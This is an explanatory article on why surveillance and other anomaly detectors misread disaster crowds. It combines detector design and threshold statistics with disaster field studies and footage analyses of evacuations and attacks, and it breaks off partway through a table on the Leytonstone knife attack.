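# How automated anomaly detectors misread crowds during disasters

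## What anomaly detectors do and what a disaster changes

An anomaly detector is a computer system that learns what is normal from records of ordinary days, scores how far each new observation differs from that, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Railway operators run detectors on station cameras, and companies and public agencies run them on computer networks, email and payments. All of them depend on people behaving roughly as they did in those records. During a disaster or a suspected attack, most people behave differently, usually for good reasons.

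In an invented case, a camera covers the concourse of a railway station when a small explosion goes off in a kiosk. Forty people run for the exits, and two others stop to lift a woman who has fallen. Over the next half hour, more people come in from the street to look for relatives and wait by the barriers with their phones out.

Disaster researchers call the running "flight", meaning movement away from a perceived danger, whether or not it is real. The arrivals are part of "convergence", the movement of people, messages and supplies towards a disaster area or a source of help. The two who stopped were "helping", which here means giving aid on the spot, often to strangers, before the emergency services arrive.

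Each of these acts could raise an alarm. In a 2020 fact sheet, Avigilon, a camera maker owned by Motorola Solutions, describes software that learns a scene by continuously observing it and flags people whose speed or location is unusual. *Unusual Motion & Activity Detection*, a guide to the same software from the dealer Day Wireless, lists location, direction, speed and absence as the anomalies an operator can select. The forty runners stand out by speed, people who walk in while everyone else is leaving by direction, and anyone kneeling in the middle of the concourse by location. An empty concourse at rush hour may count as an absence.

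From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested a system at Willesden Green station that checked for particular postures, objects and movements instead of scoring departures from normal. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists alerts for a person on the floor, for loitering in the ticket hall longer than fifteen minutes, and for raised arms. The woman on the ground would set off the floor alert, the waiting relatives the loitering alert, and anyone waving to an ambulance crew the raised-arms alert.

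### From ordinary footage to an alarm

Engineers train detectors on footage of ordinary days because they have little else. A station may have years of footage of commuters but none of a bombing. *Crowded Scene Analysis* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, notes that the crowd behaviours worth detecting may be both rare and subtle, with few examples to learn from. It also notes that human observers are severely limited in how well they can watch many signals at once, which is why stations and shopping malls want automatic alarms.

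The first step is to collect ordinary data, and the second is to score new data against them. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built a deliberately simple detector that illustrates the procedure. It starts from footage that contains only normal activity. An existing image-recognition network converts each frame into a list of numbers, so that similar frames get similar lists. These stored lists are the detector's only record of what is normal. When a new frame comes in, the software finds the five stored frames most like it and measures how much they differ from it on average. A frame unlike any of the stored ones gets a high score.

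Another common method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. After training on ordinary data, the network rebuilds similar data well and anything else badly, so the size of the rebuilding error can serve as the score. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) applies this method to movement tracks at sea. Both scores measure unfamiliarity and contain no information about harm, so a person sprinting to save a child is as anomalous as one sprinting from a robbery.

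The third step is to set the threshold. The maritime detector puts it five standard deviations above the average error on ordinary data. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about one ordinary track segment in 3.5 million would cross it. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a high percentile of the scores on ordinary data, chosen according to how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Both methods set the threshold using only ordinary data.

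Sometimes the threshold for an alert reflects how many alerts staff can review more than how unusual the events are. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026), on a bus network in Brazil, flags the top 5% of 22,605 trips, or roughly 57 alerts per service day. The paper calls this an "inspection budget" and says that no record of true anomalies exists to check the 5% against. Staff at Willesden Green received a similar number of alerts, averaging 55 a day.

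Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal frames but also flags more normal ones. When Rashidi set it low enough to catch nine in ten abnormal frames, the detector wrongly flagged a median of 26,406 frames an hour, even on scenes it had learned from. At the ten frames a second that Rashidi assumed, a camera produces only 36,000 frames an hour. Counting frames makes the detector look worse than counting alarms would, since one cyclist who crosses the picture in six seconds contributes sixty frames. A working product would merge those into one alarm and would probably use a better detector, but lowering its threshold would still produce more false alarms.

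A disaster makes the detector's alarm threshold unreliable. A fixed threshold keeps false alarms rare only while the day resembles the training days; if everyone on the concourse runs, everyone's score can exceed it. A budget rule instead flags the top 5% of the day's scores, whether the day is quiet or there is an explosion. This keeps the workload steady, but the highest scores don't necessarily belong to the attackers and could as easily belong to two people who stopped to lift someone up.

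A separate threshold for emergencies would be hard to set. The maritime detector uses a different threshold for each context, which works when the context is known and there is plenty of data from it. Nobody has a training set for the ten minutes after an explosion at a given station, and continuous learning is too slow to produce one. The initial learning period is one to two weeks, according to Day Wireless.

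Running through a concourse is a contextual anomaly, meaning that it is abnormal in one setting and normal in another. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that detectors usually treat abnormality as a property of the observation itself. The camera may also miss the context. If people are running from something outside the frame, the footage shows them running for no visible reason.

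### Where "unusual" turns into "dangerous"

A threat classifier, unlike an anomaly detector, labels behaviour as hostile or harmless. One way to build one is to train it on examples of both. Asif (2024) did roughly this in *Crowd Scene Analysis Using Deep Learning Techniques*, with a network that sorts video into normal and abnormal. The test material included a collection of hockey fight clips, in which the abnormal clips are also the violent ones. After an explosion, the two labels no longer match, because nearly everything is abnormal and very little of it is violent.

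The easier approach is to treat an anomaly alarm as a sign of hostility. Few designers say they do this. The assumption tends to enter unnoticed through wording, at any of several points.

*Cerberus* (2025), which presents a real-time video detector, describes the aim as identifying unusual activities such as traffic accidents or violent behaviour. This definition puts a person hit by a car and a person throwing punches in the same category. That is fine for many purposes, since an operator wants to know about both, but the operator can't tell from the category alone whether to send an ambulance or the police.

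The question given to a detector can itself conflate danger with wrongdoing. Newer systems use vision-language models, which take images or video and answer in text, so a designer can simply ask the model about a clip. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) asks models whether a surveillance clip is "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous". For forty people fleeing an explosion, the correct answer is yes, because the scene is dangerous. An operator who receives only the "yes" cannot tell which of the five adjectives applied or how probable the model rated that answer. In the paper's example, one clip has a 56% probability of "yes" and another has 94%, but the model answers "yes" to both. Song and Lee wrote the question to compare scoring methods on benchmarks, not to monitor a station, but it would be just as ambiguous if someone used it there.

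An alert's name can also combine what the model detects with what that is taken to mean. TfL wanted its trial to detect acts of aggression but could not get the training data the model needed, so it switched to raised arms, which the review describes as common behaviour linked to aggression. The alert was named "Arms raised, acts of aggression". But people also raise their hands to surrender, as PoliticsHome's *Test tube* observed, and some passengers at Willesden Green set off false alarms just by putting their arms in the air. TfL also saw the alert as a way for staff to call for help by raising both arms if they felt threatened and could not reach a radio.

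As Rashidi puts it, "Rarity is not threat". The test footage in that study has labels for events such as a bicycle on a footpath or a person running. Doing well on such footage shows that a detector can find rare events. Calling those events "suspicious" in a sales brochure adds a claim that the test didn't examine.

One remedy is to tell the system which event to look for. Some recent detectors accept a written definition, and Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, tested whether the definition makes any difference. They measured how well each detector ranked the named event above other abnormal events, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. LaGoVAD, a detector designed to follow definitions, scored between 41 and 49 on three collections of video. It gave shootings and explosions about the same scores whichever of the two the user had asked for.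 General vision-language models scored between 55 and 71, and Song and Lee's own method between 76 and 87, so the defect can be at least partly fixed. But the test did not measure whether a detector can distinguish a man fleeing a shooting from the shooter, which is harder than telling a shooting from an explosion and is what an operator needs in a crisis.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Four quantities describe how well a threat classifier performs, and people often confuse them. Suppose a classifier judges 104 people, 4 hostile and 100 harmless. It raises an alarm for 3 of the hostile people and 12 of the harmless ones.

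The detection rate is the share of truly hostile cases that raise an alarm, here 3 in 4. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 12 in 100. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly hostile, before anyone considers the classifier's output: 4 in 104. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. There were 15 alarms and 3 were correct, so precision is one in five. (Four hostile people in 104 is far more than a real station has. Small numbers just make the counting easy.)

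Now suppose an explosion makes 60 of the 100 harmless people run, and running is enough to cross the threshold. The same 4 people are hostile and the classifier still catches 3 of them, so the base rate and the detection rate have not changed. But the classifier now raises at least 63 alarms, of which 3 are correct. Precision has dropped from one in five to one in 21 at best, only because harmless people began to behave differently. A false positive rate that a vendor measured on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to the rate during a disaster.

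### Three questions behind one alarm

Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on what it was supposed to tell the operator. An alarm at the station could be answering any of these:

- Is something wrong here?
- Are these people in danger?
- Are these people the danger?

In the example of the forty runners, the detector might flag every one of them when whoever planted the device left hours ago. If the alarms are taken to mean that something is wrong, all forty are correct, precision is 100%, and the detector has done what its makers built it to do. But precision is zero if the alarms are taken to mean that the runners are the danger, even though the footage, scores and threshold are the same.

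The right response depends on what is happening. If something is wrong, someone should look at the picture. If people are in danger, staff should open the gates and send for medics. If people are a threat, the response may be armed police and locked doors, which are among the worst things to put in front of people who are fleeing. An anomaly score can help staff judge whether something is wrong, but telling whether people are in danger or are a threat requires information about cause and intent that the score doesn't include.

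TfL's dashboard let a supervisor mark an alert "Valid (No Action Required)" when the software had correctly detected a behaviour that needed no response, such as an employee entering a restricted area. The category is sensible, but using it requires someone to check each alert, and there is little time for that when dozens arrive together.

Systems that don't use cameras can make the same mistake. A network monitor may flag a sudden surge of requests to one website as an attack when thousands of residents are loading the same evacuation map. A spam filter may classify an official warning as junk because it is sent in bulk, uses urgent wording and contains a link. A fraud score, the number a bank's or agency's software assigns to a payment or claim, may rise when a family that has fled its home pays for fuel and a motel 300 kilometres away. In each case the data are unusual, but it is a mistake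 to infer wrongdoing from them.

Few studies have tested detectors directly on disaster crowds, so it is hard to say how often they make this error in real disasters. *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people* (2025) cites one of the few studies of actual disaster footage, Barbara Krausz and Christian Bauckhage's 2012 automatic video analysis of the 2010 Love Parade disaster. To measure a threat classifier's precision, someone would also have to establish which people in the footage were hostile. The case that detectors misread disaster crowds therefore has to rest on several kinds of evidence, each with a gap. Field studies and recordings of emergencies show how people behave, but seldom how a detector would have scored them. Crime records give some idea of how many people turn to looting or violence, but they omit incidents police never hear about. Benchmarks and evaluations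 of deployed systems measure detectors mostly under ordinary conditions. Documented failures come from real crises, but without a count of how often the same system was right.

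## What field studies found about flight, convergence and helping

Systematic research on behaviour in disasters began in the United States in the late 1940s, when Cold War officials wanted to know how the public would react to a nuclear attack. Sociologists went to the sites of tornadoes, floods, explosions and fires. They reported that people in danger are usually frightened but seldom lose control, and that many stop to help others. Later studies have mostly agreed, though they show what people do more reliably than how many do it.

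### How researchers study a disaster

*Disaster Response* (Tierney, 2009) describes how these field studies are done. Much of the evidence soon disappears, so a research group keeps trained observers on standby and sends them out when disaster strikes, or just before a hurricane. They watch the response, take notes and photographs, collect documents and talk to victims and emergency workers. After the emergency, the researchers conduct longer interviews and survey people by phone or post.

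Much of this work comes from the Disaster Research Center (DRC), which opened at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware. Its co-founder E. L. Quarantelli spent decades comparing disasters. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) draws on more than 535 DRC field studies and on research from three dozen countries.

*Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2002) draws on over 750 hours of observation and informal interviews, which began within 48 hours of the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 and continued for two months. *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006) describes a smaller study, in which three DRC researchers did 64 interviews in Louisiana during a trip of about ten days after the hurricane flooded New Orleans in 2005.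 The researchers chose people who seemed likely to know something and asked them to suggest others. This method is good for finding out what happened and why, but poor for estimating what share of a city's people behaved in a given way.

### Flight, and what counts as panic

Whether people panic in disasters depends a good deal on how panic is defined. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) sorts the definitions into two groups. The older one equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The other defines it as flight in which people disregard even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves.

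Disaster researchers mostly define panic by how people treat one another as they flee, and by that definition most running is not panic. Tierney asks whether the people who ran from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were panicking, when running was what they needed to do. The speed of the forty runners in the station concourse likewise doesn't show whether any of them panicked.

In the 1993 review, Quarantelli held that panic needs an unusual combination of circumstances:

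- People perceive a sudden and direct threat to their lives.
- They are in a very limited space.
- They believe that they can still escape by their own actions.
- They see nobody around who can help them.

Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, gives a similar list and adds that the escape routes appear to be closing fast. People in a sunken submarine or a collapsed coal mine, by contrast, tend not to panic, because they see no escape route to run for.

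A flood or an earthquake seldom meets all these conditions at once. Quarantelli concluded that panic flight is quite rare, involves very few people and ends quickly, so disaster planners can ignore it. In *Panic*, a review for general readers, Clarke (2002) quotes a later letter in which Quarantelli could recall only "a very few marginal instances" from nearly 700 field studies.

That conclusion is mainly about disasters that strike whole communities. Quarantelli thought the conditions for panic were more likely in a nightclub or hotel fire. Those settings are closer to the places where anomaly detectors work, such as underground stations, which are confined and have few exits. Studies of floods and tornadoes may therefore understate how often people panic in front of a surveillance camera, and studies of building fires are a better guide.

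Auf der Heide summarises two studies of how people behave in fires. P. G. Wood questioned more than 2,000 people who had been in 952 building fires. About 5% had done something that increased their own risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational or antisocial behaviour. David Canter and colleagues interviewed 198 people about fires in houses, hospitals and other shared buildings. These people had mostly warned others, called the fire brigade or helped people out. When someone's actions looked foolish afterwards, the cause was usually poor information in a fast-changing fire. Neither study is quite about crowds, though. Slightly over half of Wood's fires were in houses, where people generally know each other.

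The 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, killed 165 people, almost all of them in or near the Cabaret Room, which held roughly 1,200. Clarke, drawing on research by the sociologist Norris Johnson, describes people lining up calmly at the two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed or pushed, and some jumped over tables and chairs. Clarke counts little of this as panic because people did not attack or overpower those in their way. Tierney, who also cites Johnson, says there was short-lived panic in one room when the fire suddenly flared. Auf der Heide reports that National Fire Protection Association investigators found very little shoving, and that staff helped 76% of the surviving patrons surveyed to get out.

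Three reviewers reach slightly different conclusions about the same fire, partly because they classify a few desperate minutes differently. More interviews would not settle that disagreement. The reasons so many people died are less in doubt. They heard of the fire late, and the room held three times as many people as its exits could handle. Some staff got patrons out and then went back into the burning building to help others.

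### The World Trade Center and other attacks

Clarke argues that panic was unusual at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. One man who came out of the subway beneath the complex just after the first plane hit thought that 95% of the people he could see were completely calm, with a few grieving and a few running. There were only a few reports of people being trampled. Television pictures did show people running from the falling towers, and a construction worker who had been on the 34th floor of the North Tower described the scene on the stairs as "a mass panic".

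These stories prove little on their own. That man was looking at people in the street, who were not trapped on a staircase. Better evidence is that almost everyone below the floors where the planes struck survived. Clarke attributes this largely to an orderly evacuation. Their survival also depended on how long the towers stood, but a blocked staircase would have wasted that time.

In August 2005, an Air France jet ran off a runway in Toronto and caught fire. Some news outlets reported panic on board. According to Tierney, all 297 passengers and 12 crew got out in about three minutes and nobody died, which is hard to imagine if they had been fighting for the exits. Outcomes are valuable evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

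The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway may be the closest case for a threat classifier, since it was a deliberate attack in a confined public place. Auf der Heide notes that some of the forty victims Haruki Murakami interviewed used the word "panic" but described something different. One passenger remembered people leaving the train at slightly more than walking pace, without pushing. A woman who had recognised her own symptoms as sarin poisoning helped two other victims to the station office. When no ambulance could be found, the three of them walked to a hospital with a station attendant.

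### People who leave late or turn back

A more common problem than panic is that people won't leave. When Hurricane Carla threatened Texas in 1961, 70 to 80% of those on Galveston Island stayed, according to Auf der Heide, although most knew the storm would cut them off from the mainland. Newspapers nevertheless reported that more than 100,000 people were fleeing "in near panic". At the Beverly Hills Supper Club, the comedians in the Cabaret Room kept performing after staff announced the fire.

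People respond to a warning by looking for confirmation, often from one another. They also wait for their families. In a 1965 flood in Denver, 92% of the families who evacuated left together.

Correcting an anomaly detector by teaching it that people run for the exits in an emergency would make it give high scores to everyone who stands still, gathers in a group to talk or walks back in to look for a child. The field studies suggest that many people would do these things. A detector for crisis conditions would have to accept many kinds of behaviour at once, which would leave it fewer to flag.

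### Why strangers help one another

Clarke explains this orderliness by saying that the rules of ordinary life still apply in a disaster. People queue, take turns and look after whoever is with them, starting with friends and family. That accounts well for the families in Denver, but less obviously for people who take risks for strangers. When American Airlines Flight 1420 crashed at Little Rock in 1999, one survivor helped lift a row of seats off a woman. Another found a hole in the fuselage and let a flight attendant and six to eight others out before leaving himself.

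The social psychologist John Drury and colleagues, who have interviewed survivors of emergencies, explain such acts by shared identity. Passengers in a railway carriage normally have little to do with each other. If the carriage fills with smoke, they face the same danger, begin to think of themselves as "us", and treat one another more like friends. Clarke similarly suggests that an outside threat can create a sense of "we-ness".

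In *Everyone for themselves*, Drury and colleagues contrast the mutual aid that researchers keep finding with the idea of mass panic. They write that psychologists and sociologists have largely rejected that idea, but that it still influences computer models of crowds and so can affect how engineers design public spaces and evacuation procedures. The idea also survives in computer vision, where "panic" is often just a label for a crowd that starts running.

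The shared identity theory predicts that survivors who felt part of the crowd should report more helping than survivors who felt alone in it. Interviews can only partly test this, because the same person reports both the feeling and the helping in the same conversation, and someone whom a stranger pulled out of the wreckage may feel close to the crowd as a result. The theory also requires people to know that they share a danger, and those at the back of a dense crowd may not know that people at the front cannot breathe.

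### Who comes to a disaster

While some people leave, others arrive. Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson named this movement convergence in a 1957 study for the Committee on Disaster Studies. They distinguished between people coming from outside the stricken area and people moving towards particular points within it, such as a hospital.

Fritz and Mathewson listed five types of people who converge: returnees, the anxious, helpers, the curious and exploiters. Kendra and Wachtendorf found all five in New York after 11 September and added a sixth, supporters. A year later, their *Reconsidering Convergence and Converger Legitimacy in Response to the World Trade Center* (2003) added people who came to mourn or create memorials. Kendra and Wachtendorf did not rate how threatening each type looks, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the behaviour that they and others describe.

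| Type | Who they are | What could look like a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Returnees | Residents, workers and business owners coming back after an evacuation | Trying to enter a closed area; carrying property out of damaged buildings |
| The anxious | People looking for relatives and friends | Waiting for hours; going from place to place and questioning staff |
| Helpers | Volunteers, including professionals from elsewhere | Entering restricted areas without a pass; bringing tools or unlabelled supplies |
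| The curious | Onlookers | Gathering at barriers; photographing a crime scene |
| Exploiters | People who want to profit from the disaster | Often nothing |
| Supporters | People cheering on the emergency services | Approaching official vehicles; handing food to crews |
| Mourners | People who come to grieve or remember | Gathering in a sensitive place; leaving objects there |

Only the exploiters mean harm, and they may be the hardest to spot. In New York, some sold souvenirs with a false promise that part of the money would go to victims' funds, and on camera their stalls would look the same as honest ones.

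Helpers may be the easiest to mistake for intruders. They came to lower Manhattan from across the United States, often without ties to an official agency, and some talked their way into controlled buildings. Several chiropractors got into the city's Emergency Operations Center this way and treated staff. Officials complained of "continual freelance medical practice". A police officer from Illinois, who had taken leave to come, ended up standing guard.

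Even experienced people on the scene couldn't tell who was safe by looking. One official worried that a basket of chocolate chip cookies with thank-you notes from children might contain something dangerous. A driver refused doughnuts from people cheering at the roadside and later said that eating them would not be prudent. Soon afterwards, a senator received a letter containing anthrax, with a fourth-grade class named in the return address. The officials had a real threat to consider, even if almost all the cookies were harmless.

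Their solution was to check who people were. The badge system was rudimentary at first and changed almost twice a day for the first week, so even contractors with legitimate work at the site had trouble complying. In the later paper, Kendra and Wachtendorf argue that access depended on legitimacy, which people had to negotiate. Someone walking through the same gate on two consecutive days might be a trespasser on the first and an authorised volunteer on the second.

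The number of strangers can be very large. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Quarantelli cites a fire at a Canadian plant that drew 348 organisations, including 31 fire departments and at least 52 private-sector bodies. A detector that had learned who normally enters the site would have been useless there. Neither the 1957 list nor its revisions include counts of the people in each type, so they show that harmless reasons for converging are common and varied, but not what share of arrivals were exploiters.

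### Rescue by neighbours and borrowed trucks

Most rescue work starts before professional rescuers arrive. According to Quarantelli's 1993 review, survivors begin searching at once and typically account for over 90% of the people rescued. That is a round figure for many disasters, so it shouldn't be applied to any particular building collapse. Tierney likewise concludes that local residents nearly always do most of the early searching, which is the most likely to find people alive.

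Local people also know things that outsiders don't. After a gas explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, residents knew how many people lived in each house and where their neighbours tended to be at that time of day. They went door to door and searched the debris. Someone watching on a screen would have seen people approaching one house after another and climbing through the ruins of other people's homes.

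How observers interpret behaviour in a disaster depends partly on their expectations. Tierney warns that when members of particular racial or ethnic groups enter homes to look for victims, people may take them for looters. People who label clips to train a classifier could make the same mistake, and the classifier could then learn it.

Some helpers are private citizens who work together on a common task in groups that did not exist before the disaster and have no established organisation. Sociologists call these emergent groups. In *Disaster and the Social Order*, a thesis based on the sociologist Gary Kreps's records of 15 disasters, emergent groups accounted for 52 of 423 cases of organised response, or about one in eight. The rest came from established bodies, such as military units. This share probably understates informal help, because two people who lift a beam together and then go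 home are unlikely to appear as a case of organisation.

On 11 September, the owners of ferries and other vessels took tens of thousands of stranded people off lower Manhattan without a prior plan. After Katrina, hundreds of volunteers with boats, who became known as the "Cajun Navy", rescued thousands of people from the floods in New Orleans. Some agencies worked with them, and others sent them away.

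Helping may also involve taking or breaking things. On Flight 1420, passengers worked together to push an exit open. A law enforcement official in New Orleans told Barsky and colleagues about residents who took water trucks from the local plant and drove around giving out water. Even if an alarm had correctly flagged a missing truck, it would have been a mistake to take the driver for an ordinary thief.

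What looks like looting sometimes has the owner's consent. The owners of one New Orleans pharmacy asked staff from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to take charge of its medical supplies. According to a FEMA official, media coverage made it look as if the staff were breaking in and looting. This example shows that an observer can see every movement correctly and still misread the scene without knowing about the owners' request. Determining how much real looting there was would require crime records.

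Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006), in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, made the broadest attempt to describe such behaviour after Katrina. They studied Louisiana during the first three weeks, relying mainly on DRC fieldwork but also on government documents and a large database of media reports. Their systematic analysis covers hotels, hospitals, neighbourhood groups, rescue teams and the Joint Field Office. They concluded that helpful behaviour was by far the main response, despite widespread reports of the opposite, and that most improvisations did some good. A *Katrina research factsheet* summarising the study lists search and rescue and supplying necessities as the most common kinds of help.

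The study's main conclusion is believable, partly because Katrina was an unfavourable case for it. Much of the normal support had collapsed, and police, hospitals and shelters were in trouble. But the study looked at hotels, hospitals and rescue teams, where one would expect to find people helping. It is much better evidence that improvised help was widespread than that helpful acts outnumbered harmful ones by any particular ratio.

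### How far to trust the accounts

Interviewers can only talk to survivors, and the people who died at the side exits of the Cabaret Room might have described the queue differently from those who got through it. Survivors who pushed a stranger aside may also prefer not to mention it, while those who were helped will probably say so. Both problems would make a crowd seem kinder than it was, although nobody knows by how much.

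Survivors and officials use the word "panic" freely, so researchers look at the behaviour being described. A fire department official said that "absolute unrestrained panic" was rampant after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and then explained that it was very hard to keep people from *entering* the building. That behaviour sounds more like convergence than panic.

But the reviewers tend to apply this scrutiny only to reports of panic. They ask what people actually did and often conclude that it was only fear, while they usually accept reports of calm. For example, Auf der Heide quotes the novelist Jack London, who reported seeing nobody "in the slightest degree panic-stricken" on the night after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, but doesn't ask how much of a burning city one man could have seen. A fairer method would scrutinize both kinds of report equally.

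The finding that panic is rare also depends partly on a strict definition. If flight counts as panic only when it is irrational and disregards everyone else, panic will be rare almost anywhere. The finding is still informative, since people could in principle trample each other regularly, but it doesn't mean that running is rare. Quarantelli reports that some researchers wanted to drop the word "panic", and he later came to agree. That seems right for monitoring, where it would be more useful to know how many people ran, how many hurt someone and how many intended to.

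Field studies seldom provide such counts. Clarke admits that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical evidence that chaotic panic is rare. Researchers are confident that it is because experienced investigators have found little of it in hundreds of events. This is valuable evidence, but it doesn't give a rate, which proper surveys can provide. After a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional nuclear accident in the 1970s, the media reported mass flight, but a survey found that under 1% of the audience had reacted in any visible way and that none had fled.

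Most of the field studies come from the United States, and Auf der Heide cautions against assuming that other societies behave the same way. The size of the disaster may matter too. Quarantelli argues in the essay on Katrina that catastrophes, which destroy most of a community and disable its emergency services, differ in kind from ordinary disasters. He thinks individuals behave much the same in both, and generally well. Tierney is more cautious and says researchers have to show this consistency in each case.

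Some crowds did compete or flee out of control. In December 1979 about 8,000 people were waiting outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. When the doors opened, around 25 fell and 11 died. People nearby formed a cordon to protect the fallen, but the pressure from behind was too strong. Clarke blames ignorance, since those at the back could not tell what was happening. Tierney adds that first-come seating encouraged people to compete for entry. Clarke also accepts that some people fled uncontrollably from the Tokyo firestorm in the Second World War, and that football crowds occasionally stampede. In Ghana in 2001, 130 people died after police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked.

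These exceptions are serious for anyone designing a stadium, but they are also evidence against classifying a dangerous crowd as a hostile one. A crush can kill dozens of people even when no one in it is hostile, and none of these accounts describes anyone in the crowd who set out to hurt people.

The largest gap concerns attacks. In his essay on Katrina, Quarantelli says he is mainly discussing events in which nobody means to do harm, and he largely leaves out riots and terrorism. The studies from New York and Tokyo suggest that victims of an attack behave much like victims of a fire. Because these studies describe the harmless majority, they help in estimating how many false alarms a classifier would raise. But they contain almost nothing about how the attackers moved or behaved beforehand, so they can't be used to estimate how many attackers it would catch.

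## What cameras recorded in emergencies and false alarms

Cameras record people who never give interviews, including those who die and those who attack. Footage also avoids the field studies' reliance on memory, which was a weakness. Surveillance detectors take video as input, so studies of emergency footage are the closest evidence of what a detector would have to score.

In most of these studies, researchers define a set of behaviours, watch the footage and note which ones occur. A second person often codes part of the material independently. The researchers report how well the two agreed, usually as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

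### Running, filming and delay in 126 videos

Van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, collected 126 public videos of real evacuations from 107 incidents, including fires, shootings, storms, a sinking ship and alarms with no visible cause. They took 54 from a database of crowd disasters and 72 from YouTube searches for phrases such as "fire evacuation" and "terror attack". Two coders agreed on 91% of their codes in a test sample (kappa 0.81), and one of them coded the rest alone.

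They looked for three behaviours that can make an evacuation more dangerous:

- **Filming:** in 70 videos (56%), at least one person concentrated on filming instead of leaving.
- **Running:** in 60 videos (48%), at least one person ran.
- **Delay:** in 44 videos (35%), more than half of the people in view were slow to leave.

The percentages are shares of videos, and a single runner among 200 walkers was enough for a video to count. Nobody ran in just over half of the videos. The average share of people who ran must therefore have been below 48%, and probably far below it.

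The filming figure is hard to interpret because its definition seems to include whoever was holding the camera, and visitors, evacuees, bystanders or vloggers shot 83% of the videos. Only 5%, about six videos, came from surveillance cameras or webcams, which a detector would normally use.

Some people delayed leaving to wait for another adult, collect belongings or go to find out what was happening, and others were stuck in congestion. In 32 of the 78 videos where the coders could time the response from the start of the incident, it took at least 30 seconds for most people to begin leaving.

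Whether people ran depended heavily on what they could see or hear. Someone ran in 71% of the videos with a perceivable threat but in only 15% of those without one. Someone ran in 12% of the videos with an evacuation alarm sounding, compared with 65% of those without an alarm. People who hear a bell but see no fire apparently tend to walk out. The link between threat and running is partly a result of the coding method, because the coders counted screaming as a sign of threat, and people who scream are often running too.

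These videos are a biased sample of emergencies and, if anything, probably make running look more common than it is. People are more likely to upload dramatic footage and to point a phone at whoever is running. Van der Wal and colleagues also left out videos in which nobody was visibly evacuating or should have been.

### Forty passengers in one carriage

Following everyone in one small crowd avoids much of this problem. On 26 September 2017, a phone charger overheated and exploded in a carriage of a London Underground train at Tower Hill. In *Evacuation Behavior in a Subway Train Emergency*, Philpot and Levine (2022) used video of the 40 passengers in that carriage to record what each did first.

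According to *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats* (Drury, Arias and colleagues, 2023), a report on a British research programme, about 22% of the passengers in the same carriage as an explosion ran and 19% walked. Another 16% went to fetch something, 13.5% stayed and watched, and 13.5% let others through. Nearly four in five therefore did something other than run.

Philpot and Levine also examined whether the runners were clustered, and found a mixture of similar and varied behaviour. Exit choices varied too, but most passengers left by the exit furthest from the explosion, even if another was closer. Drury and colleagues take this as a sign that passengers influenced one another. Wanting to get away from a fire could also explain some of it.

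Antisocial acts were rare, and helpful ones were more common. People moved aside or pulled in their arms to let others pass, and almost everyone queued to get out. Once off the train, some asked whether others were all right or whether there was a fire extinguisher. A detector would barely register much of this, since the movement of someone letting a stranger pass looks the same as standing still.

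The Tower Hill incident was a small fire with no attacker. Drury and colleagues also describe a study by Bernardini and Quagliarini, who analysed 39 videos from eight terror-related incidents in Europe. They saw helpful behaviour in 58% of scenes, selfish or competitive behaviour in 40%, and people running far from the source of danger in 28%. These are again shares of scenes, so they don't show how many people behaved in each way. But they suggest that people may not be as considerate in every attack as they were at Tower Hill.

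### The knife attack at Leytonstone

On the evening of 5 December 2015, a man with a knife attacked a passenger at Leytonstone station in east London. *Spontaneous public response to a marauding knife attack on the London underground* (Au-Yeung, Philpot and colleagues, 2023) uses footage from 27 cameras that covered most of the station. The camera clocks showed different times, so the lead author synchronised 23 of the feeds by matching people's postures and positions across views. The team then tracked everyone who appeared over roughly 15 minutes, including the two minutes before the attack.

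About 40 passengers got off the train. The attacker walked about a metre behind his victim, near the back of the group, and the two did not interact until they reached the ticket hall. There he put an arm round the man's neck, tried to cut his throat, pulled him to the ground and kicked him.

Most people did not run at this point. Four passengers coming down the stairs tried to distract the attacker, and one of them pushed him away. Passengers on the other side of the ticket barriers stopped and watched. Dozens fled only when he began cutting the victim's neck and, according to news reports of the trial, shouting. At least seven others stayed nearby even then.

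The attacker then used a payment card to get through the barrier and left the station. Passengers came back to help the victim, and one climbed over a barrier to reach him. Another train arrived, and people began moving through the ticket hall fairly normally again while an injured man lay beside them. The attacker later returned, still holding the knife, and passed seven people without showing any aggression before he attacked again. Police subdued him with a Taser.

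The researchers sorted people's behavior into eight categories. The numbers below come from their list, in which many people appear more than once. The last column draws on their definitions and their account of the attack.

| Category | People | What they did | How they moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending | 4 | Confronted the attacker forcefully | Towards him |
| Negotiating | 4 | Tried to calm him by talking or gesturing | Towards him, or stood close by |
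| Risk assessing | 8 | Went to find out what was happening | Into danger, often then back to tell others |
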